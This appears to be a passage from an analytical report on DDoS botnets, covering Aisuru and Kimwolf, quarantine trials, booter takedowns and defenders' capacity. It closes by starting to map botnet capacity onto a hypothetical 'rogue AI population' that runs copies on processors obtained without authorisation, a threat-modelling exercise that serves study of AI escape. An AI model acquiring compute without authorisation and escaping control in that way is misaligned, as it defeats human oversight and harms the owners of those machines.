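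If an operator had instead found 945,000 bots while the average stayed at 6.8 Mbps per bot, he would have had about 6.4 Tbps. Neither more bots nor faster lines alone would have come near the actual record, because the two effects multiply. With faster lines, each newly recruited bot could send more than four times the traffic it could have sent in 2016.

The first calculation may overstate what the imaginary operator could have achieved, since he would have had to keep replacing lost devices with his methods. Aisuru's use of flaws from 2013 shows that some old methods still worked. But the growth of the device base alone does not seem to have helped much. Aisuru was the dominant botnet of its kind in 2025, yet its estimated 300,000 devices were no more than Mirai had infected by September 2016, and some of them were gained through the alleged attack on Totolink.

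This comparison ignores the devices held by Aisuru's competitors, so the total number of vulnerable devices may have been larger. Still, manufacturers had sold connected devices for nine more years, and the leading botnet did not grow nearly in proportion until Kimwolf's operators found a way past home routers. The number of infected devices then rose from hundreds of thousands to about two million within months.

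The devices were not new. *Long Live The Vo1d Botnet* (Acey9, Turing and colleagues, 2025) reported that another botnet had infected 1.6 million TVs by February 2025, months before Kimwolf spread. Proxy companies and TV box sellers had already put their software into millions of homes. Kimwolf's growth was active because its operators had to discover that they could use this software to reach and infect the boxes. It would still have been impossible without the products that other companies had sold.

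The timing also counts against faster lines as the cause of the final jump. The record attack size grew by only a tenth between the 3.47 Tbps attack reported in January 2022 and the 3.8 Tbps attack of September 2024. It then rose more than eightfold by November 2025, while traffic per bot, at 18% growth a year, would have risen by about 21%.

The slow years are weaker evidence than they look. Servers may have sent the traffic in some of those records, so botnets could have been gaining capacity without setting one. Botnet operators were also splitting the available devices among themselves, as Mirai's successors had done. A single operator with as many devices as Mirai had infected at its peak could send about 19 Tbps at 31 Mbps per device, compared with about 4 Tbps at 2016 speeds.

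The jump in 2025 may therefore reflect capacity that had grown passively for years as households upgraded their broadband. While the devices in those homes were split among many small botnets, nobody could use all of that capacity against one target. When Aisuru's operators took devices from their competitors, they also gained the bandwidth those households had added since 2016.

Once Kimwolf's operators had worked out how to spread it, others could copy the method with little effort. KrebsOnSecurity reported that after Synthient published its findings in January 2026, several new botnets did so and began competing for the same devices. By the time of the takedown that March, other groups could already use the method without Kimwolf's operators.

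## Why have clean-ups and takedowns not removed botnets?

Defenders can fight botnets by cleaning infected devices and securing vulnerable ones, or by arresting the operators and seizing their servers. Either approach would be enough if it were complete, because a botnet needs both insecure devices and somebody to direct them. In practice, the people who could secure the devices have little reason to pay for it, and when police remove one operator, others compete for the devices he controlled.

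### Who pays for an infected device?

The victim of an attack bears most of its cost. KrebsOnSecurity reports that some victims of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets put their losses and repair costs at tens of thousands of dollars.

The owner of a hijacked camera has little reason to clean it. The camera keeps working, so he loses almost nothing by leaving it infected, and cleaning it would not noticeably help the target of an attack. An attack on Microsoft's Azure in October 2025 came from more than 500,000 addresses, so unplugging one camera beforehand would have reduced it by about 0.0002%.

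Manufacturers have to pay for extra engineering and years of updates to keep a device secure, but a shopper comparing two cameras can see the price and not the quality of the software. In CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices*, Zach Edwards of the security company Infoblox says security often "takes a back seat to convenience and cost". He thinks botnets are growing because more people are buying odd internet-connected gadgets.

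Internet providers are in a better position to act, because they know which customer is using an infected address and can cut that customer off. Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, traced more than 87% of Mirai-infected addresses to household broadband networks. But a provider that cleans up its network has to pay for staff and help-desk calls and may lose annoyed customers, while most of the benefit goes to people on other networks. Only a fraction of providers quarantine infected customers.

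Larger attacks have given broadband providers slightly more reason to act. In 2025, outgoing floods from some broadband networks disrupted service for other customers, so the attacks harmed the providers too. However, a provider can protect its network by blocking the outgoing flood. That is probably cheaper than helping customers repair their cameras, but it leaves the cameras infected.

### A trial of quarantine

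Çetin and colleagues tested whether providers can get customers to clean up Mirai. They worked with a European provider that has several million broadband customers and receives daily infection reports from Shadowserver, a non-profit that tracks compromised machines. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 infected customers to three groups.

The provider placed the first group in a "walled garden", a quarantine from which customers could reach only 41 permitted domains, including webmail and online banking. When they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page with an explanation of the infection and instructions to change their devices' passwords, restart the devices and reset the router. They could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done. The provider notified the second group only by email and did not contact the third group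 for 14 days.

The researchers then watched each customer's connection for signs of Mirai, using a network telescope, decoy devices and Shadowserver's reports. They counted a customer as clean after 14 days only if no sign of infection appeared in the following 21 days either.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
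| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notification | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Quarantine worked significantly better than doing nothing (p = 0.036), but the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely. Email had no measurable effect.

Most customers in the third group lost the infection without help from the provider. Restarting a device removes Mirai, and about 37% of the infections in this group disappeared from the telescope's records within an hour. It is harder to explain why the devices stayed clean. In a laboratory, the researchers infected seven vulnerable devices, restarted them and reconnected them to the internet. Six became infected again, after an average of two to 47 minutes depending on the device. Yet only five of 97 customers quarantined earlier in 2017 showed signs of infection during five months of later monitoring.

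Some quarantined customers had made lasting changes. About 40% told the provider that they had disconnected a device, compared with 7.5% of those who received only an email. But most customers who were not notified also stayed clean for weeks, and Çetin and colleagues say they have no good explanation for this. They could not fully rule out that other malware, which their telescope did not recognise, had taken over the devices, in which case some of the "clean" cameras were still infected, under a different operator.

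The quarantine was expensive for the provider. It quarantined 137 customers in the two parts of the study, and about half of them called the help desk. Twenty-two complained that they could not work, and six threatened to cancel their contracts. Around a third ran a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera.

The trial gives a rough idea of what quarantine could achieve if every provider used it. Quarantine shortened the median infection by about 60%, from 66 hours to 26. If the average fell in proportion, the same scanning would sustain about 60% fewer bots. That reduction would happen only once, however. If traffic per bot kept growing at 18% a year, the rate estimated from the attacks on OVH and Azure, attack capacity would return to its old level in five to six years.

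The real gain would be smaller, because providers can quarantine only the customers they know are infected. On a typical day, Shadowserver's reports covered about a tenth of the infected addresses that the telescope detected on this provider's network. Malware that survives a restart would also be harder to remove, and researchers had found an early example by 2018.

### Laws on device security

Quarantine deals with insecure devices only after they have been sold, so some lawmakers have begun to regulate manufacturers. In the UK, the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned the sale of consumer devices with a shared factory password since 29 April 2024. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes further by requiring secure default settings and security updates, but under the timetable adopted in 2024, manufacturers do not have to meet those requirements until 11 December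 2027. Only their duty to report exploited flaws starts earlier, on 11 September 2026.

As of October 2026, the UK ban is in force, but the EU's main requirements are not. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the ban's effect on botnets. In the United States, a 2017 bill on the security of devices bought by the government stalled, and a similar law passed in 2020, according to Censys. Neither covered the cameras people buy for their homes.

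Any effect of such laws will probably be slow, because they cover only new sales. If every device sold from today were secure and owners replaced 15% of the remaining old devices each year, it would take more than four years to replace half the insecure ones. Hijacked devices might stay in use even longer, since the owners of PCs infected with Conficker were slower than average to upgrade.

A national law also covers only some of the vulnerable devices. In the first half of 2026, Cloudflare recorded Brazil as the largest source of DDoS requests (14.9%), followed by the United States (13.4%). A British ban does little about devices in either country. It may also not cover the weakness that Kimwolf's operators used, because their targets accepted commands without any password.

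The EU's rules are closer to the changes that made Windows PCs harder to hijack, namely automatic updates and a firewall switched on by default. If manufacturers find it cheaper to sell one secure model everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe, the rules could reduce the number of hijackable devices well beyond the EU. But the sellers of the cheapest unofficial TV boxes, which made up most of Kimwolf, seem the least likely to comply.

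### Police action against DDoS-for-hire services

Police have concentrated on the operators, and researchers have measured the results most carefully for DDoS-for-hire services, or booters. Many booters have relied on reflection rather than botnets, but their operators, like botnet operators, can set up new servers after losing the old ones.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues, in *Booting the Booters*, counted attacks with honeypots, decoy servers that attackers mistake for reflectors. Each forged query that reaches a honeypot contains the victim's address, so the researchers could count victims without contributing to the attacks. They then used a statistical model to predict weekly attack numbers from the long-term trend and the time of year, and estimated how far attacks fell below that prediction after police actions and similar events.

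*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of model to a larger operation. In December 2022, authorities seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. They seized 13 more domains in May 2023.

| Event | Fall in attacks | Duration | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
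| Sentencing in the vDOS booter case, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Takedown of the Webstresser booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Sentencing of a Mirai author and other actions, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
| Seizure of 15 booter domains and three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | Collier and colleagues |
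| Seizure of 49 booter domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | at most about 6 weeks | Vu and colleagues |
| Seizure of 13 booter domains, May 2023 | no clear effect | – | Vu and colleagues |

None of these effects lasted longer than about three months. If police repeated the December 2018 operation every year with the same result, they would prevent about 6% of each year's attacks (32% × 10 weeks ÷ 52 weeks). They would need about five such operations to keep attacks 32% lower all year, and the failure of the second wave in 2023 suggests that repeated operations may work less well.

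Growth in attacks would offset even a permanent 32% cut. In Collier and colleagues' model, the number of attacks rose by about 1% a week from June 2016 to April 2019, after accounting for seasonal changes and police actions. At that rate, attacks would return to their previous level in about nine months, even if none of the seized booters came back.

### Did the police cause the falls?

Collier and colleagues added an event to their model wherever attacks fell well below the predicted level, and found that these drops closely matched the timing of police actions and court cases. Because they picked the dates from the attack data, the match is more likely to be a coincidence than if they had chosen the dates in advance.

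The researchers' interpretation is more convincing because attacks changed differently across countries after the Webstresser takedown. They fell significantly in the United States and several European countries but not in Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146%, which the researchers attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The evidence that the December 2022 operation reduced attacks is weaker than it appears in the table, because attacks can also fall around Christmas without police action. The next table gives the coefficients from Vu and colleagues' models as percentages and compares the operation with the previous Christmas.

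| Data | After the December 2022 seizures | Christmas 2021, no seizures |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots, reflected attacks | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot honeypots, reflected attacks | −43% | +24%, not significant |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | −1%, not significant | −20% |
| Booters' own totals | −13% | −9%, not significant |

Two of the data sets that show a significant fall after the seizures also show a fall of about the same size at Christmas 2021. Vu and colleagues still think the seizures probably contributed, because only the fall after the seizures appeared in all their data sources. They treat their estimate as an upper limit.

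### How the booters came back

Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 25 returned under new domains, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters seized in May 2023 returned, typically within two days. The median time operators took to get a site running on a newly bought domain fell from eight hours after the first seizures to two hours after the second.

The returning sites had 80 to 90% fewer visits than the old ones, but attacks still recovered. The two largest booters, which accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, survived both waves, and new small services made up the rest. Many customers already knew of other sites, since about a quarter of the visitors to the seized sites tried more than one of them.

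The operation persuaded some operators to stop. One told his customers that the income was risky and unsustainable and that more police action was coming, and another offered his source code for sale. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns may mainly drive out the less committed operators. If so, the operators who remain are the hardest to remove, which would help explain why every booter seized in the second wave came back.

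Police have had more success at low cost by discouraging customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency ran search adverts to warn British users looking for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American targets kept rising. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, according to Vu and colleagues, but their effect vanished soon after they stopped.

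Services that many operators share are another promising target. The longest effect in the table followed the closure of the booter section on HackForums, a large hacking forum where operators advertised. The closure came after the forum's owner talked to an FBI agent. Vu and colleagues found that ten suppliers had handled 97% of the automated orders still reaching the seized sites. Help Net Security reports that many competing booters in 2026 have matching subscription levels and nearly identical technology, which suggests that a small number of operators may support them all.

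Some booters may also have responded to police pressure by turning to botnets. After the December 2018 operation, reflected attacks stopped growing, but from March 2019 the booters' own attack totals rose again. Collier and colleagues think the booters were moving to botnets that flood targets directly. If they are right, the operation reduced one kind of attack partly by pushing operators towards another, and an expert who counted only reflected attacks would have overestimated its success.

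### Who gets the devices after a takedown?

A takedown leaves insecure devices behind, whether attackers had infected them or only reflected traffic off them. Several attackers can use the same open server for reflection, so the others gain little when police shut one of them down. But usually only one operator controls a hijacked device, because malware such as Mirai shuts out competitors. *Examining mirai's battle over the internet of things* (Griffioen and Doerr, 2020) describes dozens of botnets that followed Mirai and competed for the same kinds of device. When one of these botnets loses its command servers, its rivals can take over its devices.

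Rivals may not take over a device immediately, because the old malware keeps them out until somebody restarts the device, even if the malware can no longer receive commands. Other bots can then infect it, and in Çetin and colleagues' laboratory they often did so within an hour. Among customers in their trial who were not notified, the median infection lasted less than three days, so rivals could take over many of the devices within a few weeks.

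The effect of a takedown on the largest attacks depends on how many rivals then share the devices. Suppose three botnets hold 200,000 devices each, 600,000 in total, and have already infected nearly everything they can reach. If police shut down one botnet and the other two divide its devices equally, each grows to 300,000. The total number of infected devices stays the same, but the largest attack that one operator can launch grows by half. If police instead shut down all three and ten newcomers replace them, each has about 60,000 devices, and the largest possible attack falls by 70%.

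The end of Rapper Bot looks like the first case. The remaining botnets quickly divided up its devices. Krebs on Security (2025) reported in August 2025 the arrest of a 22-year-old Oregon man suspected of running the botnet, which had knocked X, formerly Twitter, offline that March. About seven weeks after the arrest became public, Aisuru's operators launched their 29.6 Tbps test attack.

Aisuru's operators very probably took some of Rapper Bot's devices, but nobody has published how many. If they had taken a large number within weeks, Aisuru should have grown in August and early September, but the available counts don't show whether it did. XLab's September figure of about 300,000 bots was based on a screenshot from the spring, so it could have missed such growth. Cloudflare's data show a doubling, but they start only in late September and may include some of Kimwolf's devices. The arrest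 may therefore have contributed to the October record, but the evidence does not show that it was the main cause.

### The takedown of March 2026

On 19 March 2026, the US Justice Department announced the seizure of domains and virtual servers behind the Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid and Mossad botnets, which had infected more than three million devices. Authorities in Canada and Germany acted against the alleged operators at the same time, though CyberScoop reported that nobody had formally announced any arrests.

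The botnets differed widely in how much they used their devices for attacks. Investigators attributed about 200,000 attack commands to Aisuru, 90,000 to Jackskid, 25,000 to Kimwolf and 1,000 to Mossad. Kimwolf had infected around two million devices but accounted for only 8% of the commands, which fits the evidence that its operators earned most of their money from residential proxies. Seizing its servers therefore removed a lot of potential attack capacity but only a small share of the attacks.

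Other groups were ready to take over because several new botnets had already copied Kimwolf's method. *Aisuru and Kimwolf DDoS Botnets Disrupted in International Operation* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division, which assisted the operation, found Jackskid had also grown through residential proxies.

Cloudflare's counts of very large attacks do not show the fall that one would expect straight after a successful takedown.

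| Quarter of 2026 | Attacks above 1 Tbps | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First | 130 | 1.4 |
| Second | 805 | 8.8 |
| Third | 251 | 2.7 |

The takedown was announced with 12 days left in the first quarter. The number of very large attacks rose more than sixfold in the second quarter, then fell 69% in the third. In its third-quarter report, Cloudflare describes the fall as "possibly" a result of the takedown. But the third-quarter number was still almost twice that of the first quarter, when the four botnets had been running for most of the time.

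Netscout also reported a large increase, but its figures cannot be split into the periods before and after the takedown. It counted about 14 times as many attacks above 1 Tbps or 1 billion packets per second in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025 (an increase of 1,286%). The comparison starts from a low base, because Aisuru's operators set most of their records after June 2025. The count also includes attacks well below 1 Tbps, since a billion 64-byte packets per second is only about 0.5 Tbps.

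### Why did very large attacks rise and then fall?

The timing makes it hard to credit the takedown with the later fall in very large attacks. Bots stop receiving orders as soon as they lose their command servers, so attacks should fall at once and recover later. This is roughly what happened after the booter operations, when the falls began within about two weeks and ended within 13 weeks. After March 2026, very large attacks increased first and fell more than three months later. Evidence from the seized servers could have led to arrests or frightened other operators in the meantime, but no public reports show that it did.

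Another police operation, Operation PowerOFF, may have contributed. Authorities from 21 countries took down 53 domains, arrested four people and targeted more than 75,000 users of DDoS-for-hire services. Cloudflare links the operation to a decline in total attack traffic after April, but if it worked like earlier operations against these services, most of its effect would have worn off by the summer.

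The rise in the second quarter is easier to explain if **several successors took over the devices**. An attack of 1 Tbps needs about 32,000 bots at 31 Mbps each, the average in the attack on Azure. If a quarter of the three million infected devices were available at any moment, they could supply 23 botnets of that size. Dividing the devices among more operators would make a new record less likely but could increase the number of attacks above 1 Tbps, because more people could launch them. New operators also have a reason to launch attacks. Edwards told CyberScoop that a DDoS attack is often just a way to advertise a botnet's size.

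Netscout's findings support this explanation, since the company attributes much of the yearly increase to operators associated with Aisuru, Kimwolf, Jackskid and their successors. No new record was set in 2026, which also fits, but this is weak evidence that the takedown limited the largest attacks, because the record had already stood for four months when police seized the servers.

It is also possible that **some of the very large attacks did not come from botnets**. In the second quarter, attacks reflected off exposed directory servers rose by 580%, while attacks above 1 Tbps rose by 519%. Both fell in the third quarter, the reflected attacks almost to nothing. Reflection can produce attacks of this size, since attackers used such servers in the 2.5 Tbps attack on Google in 2017. If many of the second-quarter attacks above 1 Tbps used reflection, the takedown had little to do with either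 their rise or their fall. Cloudflare has not said how many of the largest attacks used reflection, and the similar percentages may be a coincidence.

**A few busy attackers** could also have caused the increase from the first quarter to the second. The increase was 675 attacks, which one operator could produce by launching 15 a day for 45 days, so a single campaign could look like a change across botnets in general. Monthly counts for each botnet would help distinguish these explanations, but Cloudflare's public figures are quarterly totals.

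Successor botnets best explain at least part of the rise, because Netscout's observations directly support that explanation. The cause of the later fall is much less certain. The devices could have been split among more operators, leaving fewer with enough bots to reach 1 Tbps, or operators could have found selling proxy access more profitable than attacks.

The fall did not extend to smaller attacks. Cloudflare blocked 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter, 57% more than the average for the first two quarters. Mirai variants remained very active, and one attack in August lasted almost 50 hours. Cloudflare names Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot among the new variants. Total traffic did fall, from a peak of 165 petabytes in April to a monthly average of about 123 petabytes in the third quarter.

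The takedown came at the end of the first quarter, so the quarter's low count may have had another cause. In late December, IPIDEA closed Kimwolf's route into home networks, and KrebsOnSecurity reports that Synthient's disclosure of the method in January slowed the botnet's spread somewhat. Closing a route can stop more operators than seizing one operator's server, because it can block everyone who recruits through that route. But IPIDEA was only one of the proxy companies involved, and publishing the weakness also showed other operators how to look for devices through the rest.

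## Have defenders gained as much as attackers?

Defenders who can't get rid of botnets can still build networks large enough to absorb the attacks. Better fibre and processors make a hijacked camera more powerful, but they can also help defenders. In 2016, Akamai dropped a journalist's website from its network because of attacks of around 600 Gbps. In 2025, Cloudflare absorbed a flood 50 times as large without any of its engineers having to act. But the gains have been very uneven, and smaller companies were still losing customers and going offline that year.

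### Menscher's argument

Menscher argued in 2020 that the internet's growth gives defenders more bandwidth and computing power too, while explaining how Google decides how much spare capacity to keep. His team analysed hundreds of significant attacks on Google, added credible reports from other companies, and plotted the largest attacks of the previous decade in bits, packets and requests per second. All three measures had grown exponentially, but so had the internet. After allowing for the internet's growth, he found the trend "less concerning, though still problematic".

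He did not publish the adjustment, so we don't know how much of the growth he thought it cancelled. The largest request flood Google knew of had grown from 2.7 million requests per second in March 2014 to only 6 million in 2020, and he suspected that this slow growth would lead Google to underestimate future attacks. In 2023, Google blocked a flood 66 times as large as the 2020 peak. Google builds more capacity than it expects to need, and designs its systems to slow down under extreme load rather than fail.

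Recent traffic figures only partly support the argument. Arelion's *A connectivity milestone* reports that traffic at the edge of its international network took 30 years to reach 100 Tbps, in 2023, and then doubled to 200 Tbps in two and a half years, which is growth of about 32% a year. The record for attack size stood at 3.47 Tbps in 2023 and had risen ninefold by November 2025. If Arelion's traffic is typical, the internet's growth offset only a small part of that increase. However, traffic measures use, and a defender's spare capacity may grow faster or slower.

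### Attacks as a share of one network's capacity

A more direct test is to divide the largest attack of a given date by the capacity of a large defender:

**attack-to-defence ratio = largest attack ÷ defender's network capacity**

Cloudflare has published its capacity at dates far enough apart to try this. 3DTested's *Cloudflare Announces Unmetered DDoS Attack Mitigation* gives more than 15 Tbps for 2017, and Cloudflare's *500 Tbps of capacity* gives more than 500 Tbps for April 2026. That is a 33-fold rise, or about 51% a year. The estimates in the table assume that capacity grew at this rate throughout, including the year before the first figure.

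| Date | Largest attack | Cloudflare's capacity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 0.62 Tbps | about 10 Tbps (estimate) | 6% |
| September 2017 | 2.5 Tbps | over 15 Tbps | under 17% |
| 2020 | 2.3 Tbps | about 46 Tbps (estimate) | 5% |
| September 2024 | 3.8 Tbps | about 265 Tbps (estimate) | 1.4% |
| November 2025 | 31.4 Tbps | about 425 Tbps (estimate) | 7% |
| September 2026 | 31.4 Tbps, the 2025 record | 500 Tbps | 6% |

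The first three attacks hit other companies, so the ratio shows how the worst known attack anywhere would have compared with Cloudflare's network.

Cloudflare roughly kept pace with attackers over the decade. It seems to have gained a lot of ground while the record grew slowly, then lost all of it in the fourteen months to November 2025. Defenders look much better if the comparison starts with the 2017 attack on Google, because the ratio has since fallen by more than half. Menscher's argument therefore holds up reasonably well over ten years, but it would have offered little reassurance in 2025.

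### What the capacity figures leave out

Both capacity figures are Cloudflare's own claims, and they may not measure the same thing. The 2017 figure was for "total mitigation capacity". The 2026 figure is the combined capacity of every port that connects Cloudflare to other networks, including direct connections to customers. Ordinary traffic uses some of that capacity, although the company says daily peak traffic uses only a fraction of it.

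The capacity is also divided among more than 330 cities, an average of 1.5 Tbps each. Cloudflare uses anycast, in which data centres in many cities share the same internet address and each bot's traffic usually goes to one nearby. If the 31.4 Tbps attack had been spread evenly, each city would have received about 95 Gbps. But if half of it had arrived in ten average cities, each would have received almost 1.6 Tbps, more than all its connections could carry. Cities with many internet users presumably have more capacity than average, but the 6% ratio still overstates the margin.

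Defenders' capacity can also affect the size of the attacks they record. In 2016, Cloudflare reported seeing larger attacks every time it upgraded its network. One likely reason is that a company with 1 Tbps of connections can't record a 2 Tbps attack, because the excess never reaches it. Some of the growth in record attacks may therefore come from defenders building networks large enough to measure them.

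### From Akamai in 2016 to automatic defence in 2025

Akamai and a company it later bought had protected KrebsOnSecurity for free since 2012, through 269 attacks. The site stayed up during the 623 Gbps flood of 20 September 2016. A second flood two days later reached 555 Gbps, which KrebsOnSecurity reports would have been Akamai's record at any other time. Akamai had been able to absorb the larger flood, but it asked Krebs to leave because, as KrebsOnSecurity later explained, the attacks were causing problems for its paying customers. Krebs said he couldn't really fault the company, according to Engadget's *Huge DDoS attack takes down popular security researcher's site* (2016).

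Google then accepted the site into Project Shield, its free protection service for news and human rights websites. Menscher's team wondered whether the botnet might also take down google.com. They decided that an attacker who could do that could do it at any time, so protecting Krebs added little risk. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the decision took about an hour. A small hosting company could not have reasoned this way, because its other customers might be safe until it accepted someone whom attackers wanted to silence.

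A year later, Cloudflare promised never to drop a customer because of the size of an attack. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said the network had become large enough to stop even the largest attacks without affecting other customers.

In May 2025, the operators of Aisuru attacked Krebs's site with ten times as much traffic as Mirai had sent. Google Cloud reports that its network filtered the flood instantly, even though packets arrived at more than 1,000 times the site's usual rate. *Defending the Internet* reports that Cloudflare automatically blocked a 7.3 Tbps attack the same month. In November, Cloudflare's systems handled the 31.4 Tbps attack without paging an engineer.

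Paging someone would have been of little use, because Aisuru's attacks reach full strength almost at once and usually stay there for only 30 to 70 seconds. Cloudflare's servers therefore have to detect attacks themselves. Each server samples incoming packets, lists the heaviest traffic and shares the list with the other servers in its data centre. When the software finds an attack pattern, it writes a filtering rule, and the servers drop matching packets before any other program processes them. The rule reaches every other data centre within seconds.

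Botnets got faster lines for free, whereas Cloudflare had to write its filtering software and install and pay for every connection. The internet's growth makes bandwidth cheaper for defenders, but they still have to buy it.

### Small sites and small hosts

A website without outside protection does not benefit from Cloudflare's 500 Tbps of capacity. At the estimated 2016 average of 6.8 Mbps per bot, an attacker needed about 147 bots to fill a 1-gigabit connection. At 31 Mbps, the average in the 2025 attack on Azure, 33 are enough. A site owner who has since upgraded to 10 gigabits is better off than in 2016, because the attacker would need 323 bots. An owner who kept the 1-gigabit connection is more exposed, even if botnets have no more devices than they did then.

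Companies that host game servers had a worse problem in 2025, because Aisuru's operators aimed some of their largest attacks at them. TCPShield protects more than 50,000 Minecraft servers and relied partly on OVH's network. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that after a flood of more than 15 Tbps on 8 October, OVH told TCPShield it was no longer welcome as a customer. Steven Ferguson, whose company hosts TCPShield, said the attacks had congested OVH's connections in Miami for several weeks. Akamai had made a similar decision nine years earlier, when it dropped Krebs after a much smaller attack.

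Robert Coelho, who runs DDoS protection companies for game servers, saw many providers go down several times a day that week. He estimated that a company would have to spend at least $1 million a month on network capacity to withstand such attacks. His business gives him an interest in a high estimate, but public records of server uptime also showed the outages. Help Net Security reports that DDoS-for-hire plans in 2026 ranged from free to around $20,000 a month. Those plans may not provide anything close to 15 Tbps, but an attacker needs capacity only for the minutes of an attack, while a defender has to maintain it all month.

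Large networks can spread that cost among many customers. Suppose ten hosting companies each have 1 Tbps of capacity and an attacker has 2 Tbps. The attacker can take down any one of them, but could not fill a single 10 Tbps network shared by all ten, even though the total capacity is the same. Sharing works because attackers rarely hit everyone at once, and it is a large part of what customers buy from Cloudflare or Google.

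Cloudflare goes further, claiming in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cloudflare Mitigates Record-Breaking 5.6Tbps DDoS Attack* that larger attacks make filtering equipment on a customer's own premises "obsolete". This is true of floods that fill the customer's line before they reach the equipment. But most attacks are far smaller, and a 10-gigabit line can easily carry them to a filter. Netscout, which sells such equipment, recommends using it alongside cloud filtering.

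Many attacks still reach their targets' networks unfiltered. Netscout reports that internet providers filtered 23.12% of the attacks it observed in the first half of 2026, up from 22.35% a year earlier. But the total number of attacks it observed grew by nearly a quarter, so the number that providers did not filter rose from about 5.7 million to 7 million. Some of those attacks will have failed anyway because the targets had their own protection.

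### Internet providers whose customers send the attacks

Dobbins reports that the outgoing floods that disrupted some broadband networks in 2025 exceeded 1.5 Tbps. At 31 Mbps per home, a flood that size takes about 48,000 homes, or 1% of the customers of a provider with 4.8 million. At 2016 speeds, the same homes would have sent about 0.33 Tbps. A provider that sells faster upload speeds therefore increases the floods leaving its network, and has to enlarge the links its customers share just to withstand those floods as well as it did before.

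Floods of more than 4 billion packets per second also caused parts of some routers to fail. Help Net Security reports similar failures in 2026 where protective measures were missing, so better-configured routers might have kept working. On mobile networks, a flood can also use up the radio spectrum that phones share.

The extent of the damage is uncertain. Advanced Television's *Qualitative shifts in DDoS attack sophistication* (2026) lists outbound attacks on broadband and mobile services among Netscout's main findings, but Netscout sells equipment for stopping such attacks. Comcast, whose customers' devices had sent some of the traffic, told KrebsOnSecurity that it was unaffected and could handle the load.

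Providers are nevertheless well placed to stop these floods, because they can filter the traffic before it combines. A flood that reaches its target at 15 Tbps may leave each home at only 31 Mbps. Dobbins says providers should treat outbound filtering as seriously as protection against incoming attacks, but many have not installed it.

### When both sides grow equally

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. It starts with a defender who can afford a wall along only half of his border, so the attacker goes round it. If the defender doubles his spending, he can close the gap, which makes the second half of the wall worth far more than the first. Doubling both armies and both budgets may therefore change who wins, even though the ratio between them stays the same.

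They show the same effect with software flaws. Suppose a program contains ten unknown flaws. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender does not. If the attacker finds A flaws and the defender finds D, each at random, then on average:

**usable flaws = A × (10 − D) ÷ 10**

| Flaws found by each side | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
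| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

If attackers and defenders improve equally at finding flaws, the attacker benefits at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once each side can find more than half of the flaws, further equal improvement helps the defender, who has found so many that few are left for the attacker alone.

The model leaves out new flaws, so it fits cheap cameras and routers poorly, because manufacturers keep releasing new products. Finding a flaw also does little good if owners never install the fix. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defenders to win in the long run only if they can find most of the flaws faster than developers introduce new ones. For household devices, equal growth in attack and defense probably still helps attackers.

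Outbound filtering could follow the same curve. If a million bots are spread evenly among internet providers, and a fifth of the providers block outgoing floods, the operator can use 800,000 bots. If the number of bots and the share of providers with filters both double, he can use 60% of two million, or 1.2 million. If both double again, he can use 20% of four million, or 800,000. If every provider then installs filters, he can use none. Extending a partial defence can therefore be worthwhile even if attack capacity has grown for years despite it.

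A contest of bandwidth alone has no such turning point. A 1 Tbps link that receives 2 Tbps of traffic loses half of it, and so does a 10 Tbps link that receives 20 Tbps. Defenders therefore gain only by growing faster than attackers, sharing capacity or filtering traffic better.

### Absolute and relative capacity

Some of the harm that botnets do depends on their capacity relative to that of defenders. A flood of 31.4 Tbps would have been twice Cloudflare's capacity in 2017, but was a small fraction of its capacity in 2025. If a botnet and Cloudflare's network both double in capacity, the botnet is roughly as dangerous to Cloudflare's customers as before.

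Other harm depends on attackers' absolute capacity, either because the defence has not grown, as with the website that still has its 2016 connection, or because bandwidth is no defence, as with fraud. Criminals used 911 S5's household addresses for fraudulent unemployment claims, and a larger Cloudflare network would not have prevented any of them.

How far defenders must suppress a botnet depends on whether they want to limit its total traffic or its traffic relative to the target's network capacity. Suppose traffic per bot keeps growing by 18% a year. To hold total traffic constant, defenders would have to cut the number of bots by about 15% a year, from 100,000 to around 22,000 after nine years. But if the target's network capacity grows by 51% a year, the number of bots could rise by 28% a year, to about 900,000, before the ratio of traffic to capacity increased. A botnet that Cloudflare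 could withstand could therefore be far too large for a game host in Miami or a shop with an old connection.

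## What would take the place of the device base for a rogue AI population?

A botnet's attack capacity depends on how many devices its operator has infected, how many of them respond and how much traffic each one sends. A rogue AI population would have little use for traffic, but every copy would need a processor to run on. The equivalent formula is therefore about computing power:

**capacity = accessible processors × share running at a given moment × useful work per processor**

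| Botnet | Rogue AI population |
|---|---|
| Device base: all machines connected to the internet | All processors that can run a capable model |
| Vulnerable pool: devices that known methods can infect | Computing power that the population can obtain without authorisation |
| Infected devices | Accessible processors |
| Share that answer the order | Share switched on and running a copy |
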